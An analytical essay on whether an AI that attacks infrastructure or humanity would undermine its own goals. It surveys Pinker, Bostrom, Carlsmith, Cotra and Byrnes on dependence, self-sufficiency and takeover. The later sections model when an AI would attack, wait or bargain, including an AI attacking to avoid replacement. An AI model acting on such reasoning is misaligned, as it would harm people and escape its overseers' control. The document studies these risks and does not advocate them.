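# Would a destructive AI defeat its own goals, and does catastrophe need a coherent motive?

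## The objection that destruction would not serve an AI's goals

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe disasters in which an AI system attacks power grids, supply chains or the people who run them. In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or more, with human extinction as the extreme case. A common objection is that such an attack would make no sense for the AI. The objection holds that a system with a narrow job gains nothing from a blackout and would often harm itself, because it runs on electricity and on machines that people build and repair. If the objection is right, many of these scenarios can be rejected without settling how capable AI will become.

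Suppose that a company gives an AI control of a factory's production schedule, purchasing and machines, and tells it to maximise output. The factory makes 1,000 units a day and draws its power from the public grid. If the AI attacked the grid and cut the power for a week, the factory would lose 7,000 units, and more if its suppliers, who use the same grid, were slow to restart. The computers that run the AI might also go down. The attack would increase output only if it led to more than 7,000 extra units some other way, and normally it would not. An AI that can work this out would leave the grid alone, and would even have a reason to protect it, for example by cutting the factory's demand on a hot afternoon when the lines are near their limit.

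### Three claims that people run together

People usually state this objection as a single claim, but it combines three that support different conclusions: that the AI has no wish to harm anyone, that doing harm would deprive the AI of something it needs, and that a capable AI would see this and refrain.

If the AI has no wish to harm, it follows only that it will not damage the grid for the sake of the damage. The factory AI has no wish to harm the fish in the nearby river, but it might still pump hot water into the river because that is the cheapest way to cool the machines.

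An AI that needs the grid has a reason to spare it, but other reasons can outweigh that one. The reason also covers only what the AI needs, for as long as the AI needs it. The factory would make just as many units if a fishery died. If the company builds its own generators, the AI has less reason to spare the public grid, even though its goal has not changed. The argument looks strongest in the extreme case, where an AI kills the people who maintain the grid and make its chips. As AI Impacts puts it, that AI would destroy the system that sustains it.

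An AI could have a reason not to attack and still attack, so the objection needs the claim about foresight to predict what the AI will do. An AI that can forecast the outage, and whose choices depend on such forecasts, will not choose the attack when the losses exceed the gains. An AI that forecasts badly might still choose it.

Together, the claims make a sound argument for a narrow conclusion. An AI that steadily pursues output, depends on the grid, foresees the effects of a blackout and has nothing larger to gain will not black out the grid on purpose. The argument needs all four conditions. A more capable AI is better at foreseeing that a blackout would harm it, but it is also better at finding substitutes for the grid, the suppliers and the staff, so it depends on them less.

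### Pinker's version, and the reply about malice

The best-known form of the objection comes from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, in *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from the book *Enlightenment Now* that Popular Science published in 2018. Pinker's main argument is that doomsayers confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else, since "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans have both intelligence and goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers design an AI, so its intelligence need not come with those goals. It could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, clever blobs that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. In *Tech Prophecy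 and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker accordingly attributes history's megalomaniac despots to the evolution of one species of primate rather than to an inevitable feature of intelligent systems.

This claim concerns malice, or more exactly the lust for power. The 2018 article also touches on an AI's dependence on people. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a faster chip in an instant but then has to manufacture it, in plants that need huge amounts of energy and materials from all over the world. Pinker concludes that without human cooperation, even an AI with a will to power would remain a brain in a vat.

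The standard reply is that the worry never depended on malice. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) makes this reply to Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had quoted Pinker in support of the objection. Builders who clear land for a suburb kill many ants without hating them, because they want houses, the ants are in the way, and the builders are far more powerful. Nor does a system need feelings to do harm. Torres borrows the risk scholar Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which strikes its target without emotion. Fuller statements of the case don't rely on hatred or ambition either. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI more capable than humans will very likely be goal-oriented,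 will very likely have the wrong goals, and will be lethally dangerous if it does.

The reply answers the claim that destruction requires malice, but not the claim that destruction would set back the AI's own goals. The builders need nothing from the ants, but the factory AI needs a great deal from the grid and the people who run it. A critic can therefore concede that malice isn't necessary and still ask what the AI would gain.

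Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies in part that Pinker has repeatedly underrated AI progress. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would manage the simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 did such sums easily, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics. Alexander is right about Pinker's record, but Pinker's mistakes about what AI can do don't refute the objection about its motives.

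*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with one ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI spreads factories and solar panels over prairies and icecaps for about three months, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. The story may have flaws, but the claim that killing people would deprive an AI of things it needs doesn't fit it well, because this AI has its own factories and power supply before it attacks anyone.

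### Final goals, instrumental goals and the paperclip maximiser

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For the factory AI, output is the final goal. Electricity, spare parts, the grid operator's goodwill and the AI's own continued running are all instrumental. The claim that damaging the grid would set the AI back concerns only instrumental goals. The AI protects the grid because doing so helps it achieve something else, and it could lose that reason if the grid stopped being useful.

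The standard account of how goals relate to intelligence is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which need not include good sense about what is worth wanting. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could be a superb planner. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He presents the thesis as a claim about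 what is logically possible, so it leaves open what goals training will produce.

Pinker and Bostrom agree more on this point than the tone of their dispute suggests. Pinker's claim that "goals are extraneous to the intelligence" is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It is fair to infer from it, as Pinker does, that there is no reason to expect a clever machine to want domination. It is also fair to infer, as Bostrom does, that there is no reason to expect it to want anything good.

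Bostrom's best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is indifferent to people, but they are made of matter it could use, and they might try to switch it off. The argument relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Even a modest goal might not be safe. An AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to count them again and again, as long as the extra checking didn't sacrifice anything else it valued.

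That thesis is the contested part, and critics have also objected to attempts to prove versions of it as theorems about power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an intelligent agent could have any goal, but points out that Bostrom still has to explain what it is for an action to "promote" a goal. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, doubts that anyone has defined the idea clearly enough for it to predict anything.

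Bostrom's conclusion is more conditional than the popular picture of the paperclip maximiser. He accepts that an AI's best route to its goal might be to promote human welfare, and that an agent that can't easily gather and use resources may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort. But if an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". On this view, the objector is right that the factory AI is safe for the grid while it needs the grid, but that need does not guarantee the grid's safety permanently.

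Pinker calls the paperclip story "self-refuting", and says the same of a story in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He argues that such stories require humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but can't grasp what its owners meant, even though interpreting a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence. This is a strong objection to stories in which the AI misunderstands an order. It is much weaker against an AI that understands its owners but pursues something else, because an AI can predict what people want without adopting it as its own goal. Testing also helps less than Pinker supposes. A factory AI that depends on the power grid would spare the grid in every test that left this dependence in place,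 so those tests wouldn't show what it would do once it no longer needed the grid.

The paperclip maximiser deserves some of the scorn it gets as a forecast. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) treats such thought experiments as a better guide to human fears than to AI. The example does establish that great intelligence and a trivial goal can go together, but not that an AI with a strange goal must be dangerous. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

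### What a coherent motive is

The factory AI and the paperclip maximiser both have a coherent motive, meaning an aim that persists across situations and directs a system's actions towards one outcome. The factory AI pursues output when it schedules a shift or negotiates with a supplier, whether or not a manager is watching. Both are also optimisers, systems that search for the actions that score highest on some measure.

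A system can act harmfully without such an aim. In a comment thread at Human Progress, one writer denied that today's language models have any "persistent, cross-context objective" and attributed their apparent motives to role-play that changes with context. Another replied that a model that resists shutdown only in some contexts is still not indifferent to shutdown in those contexts. Both can be right, because an intermittent tendency is not a coherent motive but can still lead to sabotage when it appears.

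Defenders of the objection predict that the AI will refrain from destruction because it weighs today's action against tomorrow's output. They seldom mention that only a system with a coherent motive can do this. If the AI has no such motive, the argument that it would scheme fails, but so does the argument that it would hold back out of prudence.

### Intending, foreseeing and contributing

The word "attack" suggests that the AI means to do the damage. Moral philosophers distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely foresees, mostly to decide how much blame it deserves, but the distinction also helps with prediction.

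Suppose the factory AI trips the circuits that feed a neighbouring town to leave more power for its own machines. It intends the blackout, because that is how it frees up the power. It also foresees that some patients at the town's hospital will die, but it may not intend their deaths, since they do nothing for output.

Now suppose the AI runs every furnace through a heatwave, although it has forecast that the load may cut off the town's power. Here it foresees a possible blackout but doesn't intend one, because its plan would work just as well, and probably better, if the grid held.

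Or suppose that it buys power by a simple rule, that two hundred other factories use the same rule, and that their combined demand brings the grid down one evening. The AI has contributed to a blackout that it neither intended nor foresaw. An AI can also contribute by being used in an attack. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers human attackers who use AI to cause $100 billion of damage. That would take a blackout of about a week for some 100 million people, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. The motive in that case is the attackers', and whether the blackout would serve the AI's own goals hardly matters.

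The sentence "AI destroys humanity" could describe harm that an AI intends, foresees or merely contributes to. Svarc, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, takes such claims to imply only that AI systems have some minimal causal responsibility, and a system can have that without any plan to harm. The objection is strongest against intended harm. It applies to foreseen harm only if the AI itself bears the loss and takes it into account. Because the objection is about what an AI would choose, it doesn't apply where the AI contributes to a harm it never weighed.

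Harm could still come about in these ways:

- An AI could attack on purpose because it expects to gain more than it loses.
- It could gather power as a means to its goal and leave people unable to take that power back.
- It could ruin something that people need and it does not, as a side effect of pursuing its goal.
- It could make a mistake and damage the very thing it depends on.
- Training could leave it with a harmful motive that serves no larger plan.
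- Many AI systems, companies and governments could together produce a disaster that none of them aims at.

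## How far AI systems depend on the infrastructure they might damage

Whether destruction would set an AI back depends on what the AI needs and how soon a shortage would stop it. Today's AI systems run on chips in data centres, which people keep supplied with power, repairs and new chips. Without people, some of these supplies would fail within days, while the loss of others would matter only after years.

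### From the power supply to the mine

Electricity is the most urgent need. A data centre's batteries usually last only minutes, long enough for its diesel generators to start, and the generators usually have fuel for a day or a few days. After that the AI stops unless someone delivers more diesel or restores the grid. Engineers might restore the grid within hours if an attack only tripped some switches, but if it destroyed large transformers or power stations, repairs could take years even with every engineer at work. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports backlogs of several years for transformers and other grid equipment, and waiting lists of four to seven years for new gas turbines.

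A loss of cooling can stop the AI even sooner. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so if the pumps and fans fail while the chips are working, they overheat within minutes and have to slow down or switch off. The risk depends partly on the climate, because hot and humid places need chillers, while outside air does much of the cooling in cold regions.

A data centre with power and cooling still needs repairs. Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model for 54 days on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The training run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost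 chips at a rate of about 9% a year. A restart clears many such faults, so the actual rate was probably lower.

Training is fragile because all the chips work on one job, which a single fault can halt. An AI that has finished training can run as many separate copies, most of which keep running when one machine fails. Operators still need spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. Without technicians, a cluster would probably lose chips gradually, unless a cooling pump or power transformer failed and shut down a whole data hall.

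If all chip production ended tomorrow, an AI with power and maintenance could run for years, perhaps more than a decade, on a shrinking stock of chips. The research group AI Impacts gives GPUs a life of about five to seven years, which is a fair figure for hard use, but chips can last longer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five or six years and lighter work for several more. Its estimates assume 20 years for the cooling system and 25 for the power equipment. Owners also retire many chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues bought 128 used GPUs of a type released in 2018 and ran language models on them for a year. They tested the chips first, removed the unsuitable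 ones and kept 10% spares.

An AI would need new chips once its existing ones wore out. Specialised mines supply very pure quartz, plants turn it into silicon wafers, and a fabrication plant, or fab, uses lithography machines to etch circuits into the wafers. Only a few companies can do each step, and AI Impacts points out that they are scattered across the world. Their engineers learn much of the work from one another on the job, not from manuals, and other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy. An AI could do without the fabs and mines while its existing chips lasted, but replacing those facilities might take longer than that.

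AI systems are already becoming less dependent on the public grid. A grid connection can take more than five years in some regions, so companies have started to build their own power supplies. Newkirk and colleagues modelled sites that run only on solar panels and batteries. When they included the value of starting sooner, one such design was the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or 55% if gas turbines arrived faster. In their model, the panels last 25 years and the owner replaces the batteries once, after year 13. An AI at such a site could do without the public grid, but it would still need people to make repairs and produce chips.

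### Would killing everyone be suicide for the AI?

In the post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger uses this dependence to argue against sudden extinction. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. Heninger was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI with nobody to sustain it would not survive either.

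One of the four objections the post considers is that a very capable AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself. Heninger accepts that this is possible, but argues that the AI could not be sure without practice, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills.

Heninger argues that an AI could not easily practise running its own infrastructure first, because people would catch it making semiconductors or maintaining a power grid much more easily than they would catch it lying about its goals. This seems to assume that the AI would have to practise in secret. Companies have their own reasons to train AI to run factories and power stations, so it might learn much of this openly.

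The AI might also enslave or persuade the people who already have the skills. Heninger thinks this would be hard, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant specialists, wherever they live. Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives, in which case the argument fails. But Heninger points out that an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. He still allows that an AI might destroy others and itself, as some people do.

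Some readers were not convinced. One complained that the post doesn't try to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial remedies. Another argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once could presumably foresee the maintenance problem and would already have secured its independence. A further comment suggested that the AI could keep a fraction of humanity at work, find a simpler way to make computers, or start with enough automated industry to give it years to learn repairs. One reader worried more about a weaker system, which might play the part of a villainous AI, wreck communications and power, and discover only later that nobody was left to maintain it.

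The comment about foresight is a good answer to Yudkowsky's critics, but if it is right, so is much of what Heninger wanted to show. An AI that plans ahead would not kill everyone until it could operate without them, or at least thought it could, so the remaining question is when it will reach that point.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). It consists of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they need, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI clever enough to run a power station doesn't qualify if people still do the physical work there. Cotra doubts that AI this capable would depend on human labour for more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would be racing to automate.

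A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three levels of automation within an industry. At adequacy, machines can produce something without people. At parity, removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would speed it up. Cotra notes that no major industry has reached even adequacy, so farming today would produce nothing without people.

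These levels help with the objection because they separate whether an AI could survive without humans from whether it would be worse off without them. Past adequacy in the industries that make and power AI, an AI might survive the loss of every human, but its production would still fall sharply. Its output would be unaffected only past supremacy.

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

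An earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), gives an even longer estimate. It lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to mining, and concludes that full independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology. However, the difficulty ratings behind this figure came from language models, so it deserves little weight.

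#### Hands and repairs

Much of the debate between Cotra and Lee concerned robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra agrees that these are not very useful yet. She suspects that the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robot bodies much more useful. Lee is less optimistic about the bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing.

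Lee also worries about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. His favourite comparison is Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well when Lee saw them at George Mason University, and he expected them to spread quickly. Six years later the company is much larger, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee expects factories to keep pairing cheap, specialised machines with a person who carries the parts and fixes breakdowns. He accepts that reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

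#### What the engineers know

Lee then asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating such jobs would be profitable. She added that a more general AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

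The reply about profit is persuasive for the fabs, because demand for chips already exceeds what TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, can supply. It is weaker for the thousands of less lucrative trades that supply them, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, so the argument again depends on robots.

It is unclear how automated chip fabs are now. Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there mainly to fix faults, but he says he knows little about the industry. Cotra would like someone to find out how automated TSMC is and to map the rest of the supply chain, from mines to power plants.

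#### How many people?

Such a map would also help answer a question that Cotra considers important for AI takeover: "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" She guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of human workers an AI needs could fall before it reaches zero. Cotra asked about an AI with millions of robots and only a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread around the world. If the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't. Lee's point about geography is reasonable, but an AI with time to prepare could stockpile ore or redesign its machines to use fewer materials.

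The gap between ten years and fifty reflects different judgements about robots and about how quickly a very capable AI could invent alternatives, since neither forecast rests on a count of the people involved. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that AI could bypass most of today's industry by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks these might take decades to develop. Both would revise their views if the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots changed faster or slower than they expect.

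### Could a few AIs rebuild from scrap?

Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense requires an industry that can keep growing. An AI might survive with much less if it could use what people left behind. This idea came up in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The post defends an old scenario in which a small team's AI becomes superintelligent very quickly on very little hardware.

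A commenter objected that even a superintelligence would depend on long supply chains. If it broke civilisation, its robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months, and it might then need 300 to 3,000 years before it could mass-produce robots. Byrnes asked what exactly would break, and imagined that everyone had died except for one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots salvaged another chip and panel, the AI could run another copy of itself. Solar panels last about 30 years, GPUs might last for decades with careful cooling, and the world's houses and data centres hold huge numbers of both, so the AI would have plenty of time to rebuild a chip industry. That industry could also be much simpler than ours. The AI could use electron-beam machines, which are slower than the best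 lithography tools but easier to build, and make up for their slowness by using millions of them.

The commenter replied that the power grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes answered that he had included solar panels for this reason. Many household systems shut down along with the grid, but a good electrical engineer could rewire them with car batteries and common parts. The commenter then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

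Other work gives Byrnes some support on the hardware. Newkirk and colleagues assume almost as long a life for solar panels as Byrnes does, and Cao and colleagues got a year of useful work from chips that data centres had thrown out. Their software spread a 70-billion-parameter language model over as many as 80 old GPUs, each of which ran a layer or so and passed its results to the next. Power would be inconvenient to supply, but it isn't an obvious barrier. Newkirk and colleagues put the average draw of a machine with eight modern GPUs at 7.3 kilowatts. A 400-watt panel in a sunny place averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so the machine would need batteries and about 90 panels, which could come from several houses. If Byrnes is right that a future AI could fit on a single chip, it would need only about a dozen panels.

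The robots are the doubtful part, because the AI's workforce grows only if each robot can build or restore more than one other before it fails for good. If a robot lasts a year and takes another robot a month to rebuild, each could produce about twelve more, and the AI would soon have plenty. If a robot lasts a week and takes two weeks to rebuild, they would all break before the AI got very far. Byrnes notes that a fingerless robot made by students for $20,000 can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, but replacing a worn motor in another robot's elbow with salvaged parts is much harder. Cao and colleagues also had working shops, a stable power supply and human hands.

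The scrap argument shows that an AI could become independent without first taking over the whole semiconductor industry, if it had a few dozen robots good enough to repair one another. That could happen well before an economy runs without people, and it would be harder to spot. The argument does not show that today's AI could outlive us.

### Smaller attacks, and rule through human workers

The argument from dependence applies most strongly to an AI that would kill everyone before it could replace them, and much less to one that would cause a regional blackout. An AI with copies spread evenly across ten regions would lose about a tenth of its capacity if one region lost power. Repair crews would restore the power for their own reasons, which would also bring the AI's machines back online. The week-long blackout that GovAI considered would therefore only interrupt such an AI, even though it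 would be a catastrophe for the people affected. The factory AI is more vulnerable because its production depends on one site and one grid.

Dependence also offers little protection against an AI that governs people and keeps them at work. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. She therefore warns against waiting until AI systems are self-sufficient to put safeguards in place. Lee thinks an AI could in theory make a society's major decisions and give people orders through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

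Workers whom an AI still needed would have some bargaining power. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might deliberately delay the technologies that make AI self-sustaining to keep that leverage, though he warns that this could also set AI and people against each other. But workers can use their leverage only if enough of them refuse at once, and rulers have always depended on people who could in principle have stopped working. Byrnes made this point with Stalin, who gained control of a country he could not have fed or supplied alone. The commenter who had pressed him about supply chains agreed that a successful AI takeover would probably look more like Stalin's rise, with patience and alliances first. Such an AI would have good reason to keep the power on and its workers alive, but its dependence on them would not be a reason to give up control.

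## When a costly attack could still serve an AI's goals

An AI might attack the people and machines it depends on, despite the harm to itself, if it expected to gain more than it lost. Governments sometimes start wars for the same reason, knowing they will lose lives and money. Whether an AI could do this depends on what it is like and what it would get by staying peaceful.

### What an AI would have to weigh

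In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith asks when an AI would go rogue, that is, seek power in ways its developers did not intend. He sorts the conditions into agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions require an AI to be able to search for plans and compare them, and its behaviour must come from that planning. A language model, for example, can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The AI must also stick to a plan long enough to finish it, and going rogue must be among the plans it considers. The motivation conditions require it to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to win power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers, but it has no time to seize them.

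Together, these conditions nearly require a coherent motive. The AI doesn't need a single aim that explains everything it does, but it must keep some aim steady through all the steps of a plan. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions, at least weakly. He expects later ones to meet nearly all of them, because companies want AIs that can carry out long projects, such as helping a business grow over five years.

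He is less sure about incentives. An AI could meet every other condition and still judge that going rogue was a bad bet. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with about a fifty-fifty chance of getting away with it. She would weigh four things:

- **Satisfaction** is how happy she is with the peaceful option, which is to keep her job and salary.
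- **Ambition** is how much she wants the $10 million, given that she would have to spend it on the run under another name.
- **Inhibition** is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing it would take to get the money.
- **Aversion to failure** is how much she wants to avoid ending up in prison.

An AI's dependence on infrastructure affects how much it would want to take over, because an attack that wrecks the grid would leave it in control of a damaged world. Carlsmith compares this to a country that can conquer its neighbour only by destroying the neighbour's people, industry and resources.

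Much of the older writing on AI risk skips this weighing because it assumes a superintelligent AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure, and it could choose a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing. It would then go rogue if it even slightly preferred ruling the world to its best peaceful option. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that very fast progress would produce an AI this powerful, but he doesn't think it is obvious. Developers could use existing AIs, only somewhat weaker, to improve security and watch the new one.

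### Putting numbers on the choice

Carlsmith does not turn these quantities into a formula. The rule below is an illustration, not his own, and it adds the chance that the AI could keep itself running after it won. The AI attacks if

p(qV − C) − (1 − p)F > S

where:

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds
- q is the chance that the AI can then keep itself running
- V is the value of the power it wins
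- C is the cost of the steps it takes to win, including anything it dislikes doing
- F is the cost of failure
- S is the value of its best peaceful option.

Suppose V is 100, C is 10, F is 50 and S is 40. If the AI is certain it can run itself afterwards, q is 1 and a victory is worth 90. The attack is worthwhile if 90p − 50(1 − p) is more than 40, so p must exceed 0.64.

Now suppose the AI has only an even chance of keeping its power stations and chips working without people, so q is 0.5. A victory is then worth 50 − 10 = 40, the same as staying peaceful, so the AI would have no reason to attack even if it were certain to win.

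But suppose the AI expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals. It then has much less to lose, so S falls to 5. With q still at 0.5, attacking serves the AI's goals better than not attacking if p exceeds 0.61.

| Chance of running itself afterwards (q) | Value of staying peaceful (S) | Chance of success needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | More than 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 40 | No chance is high enough |
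| 1 | 5 | More than 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 5 | More than 0.61 |

The objection that an attack would be self-defeating is mainly a claim that q is low. A low q can be enough to make an attack not worthwhile for an AI that is content with its situation, however strong the AI is, but the same q may not be enough for an AI that expects deletion. With these numbers, even if victory were certain, an attack would be worthwhile for the contented AI only if q were above 0.5, while the threshold for the AI that expects deletion is only 0.15. The objection therefore depends on the rarely stated assumption that the AI has something worth keeping.

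The numbers are invented, and the rule simplifies a good deal. It treats a victory that the AI can't sustain as worthless, although an AI whose chips would last ten years might achieve most of what it wanted in that time. It also leaves out damage from the fighting. If the fighting destroyed 30% of what the AI hoped to win, V would fall to 70, and the contented AI would need a p above 0.82 even if it could certainly run itself.

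The rule also shows why developers have several ways to prevent an attack. They can give the AI better motives, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or change what it can do, which he calls option control. He thinks people working on AI safety focus too much on the extreme forms of both, such as an AI that would be trustworthy with any amount of power. Societies prevent crime partly by making it hard and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly. He favours making the peaceful option better for the AI, but urges great care about making a failed attack worse for it, for both ethical and practical reasons.

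### Attack now, or wait?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that can confront people at any time. While it cooperates, it earns a reward at each step, but there is a fixed chance that people will shut it down for good. If it confronts them, it takes a one-time loss and then earns the same reward forever, because nobody can stop it.

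The result depends heavily on the AI's patience. Suppose the AI faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step and values each step's reward at 99% of the one before. Cooperation is worth about 50 steps of reward and takeover about 99, so the AI attacks if the attack itself loses it less than about 49 steps of reward. If it values each step at only 90% of the one before, cooperation is worth about 9.2 and takeover 9, so it stays peaceful even if the attack itself loses it nothing.

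Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will turn to confrontation by default unless people align it well or restrain it. He adds that there can be no stable peace with an AI that would lose nothing by attacking, because people who understood its incentives would shut it down first. However, his model assumes that every takeover succeeds and that the AI can run indefinitely afterwards, which removes the problem of dependence. If its machinery instead had a 1% chance of failing permanently at each step after the takeover, takeover would be worth about 49 steps before subtracting any losses from the attack, slightly less than cooperation.

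Because conditions never change in this model, the AI attacks at once or not at all. In reality, an AI might gain a lot by waiting, because q may rise without any effort on its part as companies automate the industries it needs. But if it waits, its developers may replace it before it acts.

Suppose the AI in the earlier example expects to win with probability 0.8 whenever it attacks. If it attacks now, with q at 0.5, the attack is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 50 = 22. If it waits a year, until q is 0.9, the attack is worth 54. If its developers replace it during that year, it gets 5. Waiting is better unless the chance of replacement is above about 65%.

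An AI that planned ahead would therefore often behave well for as long as it depended on people. But an AI that expected to be replaced soon might attack while it still needed people and ruin itself as well as them, which would be desperate but not necessarily irrational.

An AI is less likely to attack early if the next model will share its goal, because it loses little by being replaced and can leave any attack to its successor. People may also become more dependent on AI over time, which would raise p as well as q and give the AI another reason to wait. But it wouldn't have to wait until it was completely self-sufficient if it could rebuild from what people left behind.

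### Why a deal usually beats a fight

Besides attacking or carrying on as before, the AI could bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides could have kept. If they could foresee the outcome, they could agree to it in advance and avoid the destruction. Even if they can't, there should be some way to divide what they are fighting over that both prefer to the gamble of war.

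In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI. He considers AIs that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He excludes far stronger AIs because they would lose too little in a war to have a reason to bargain.

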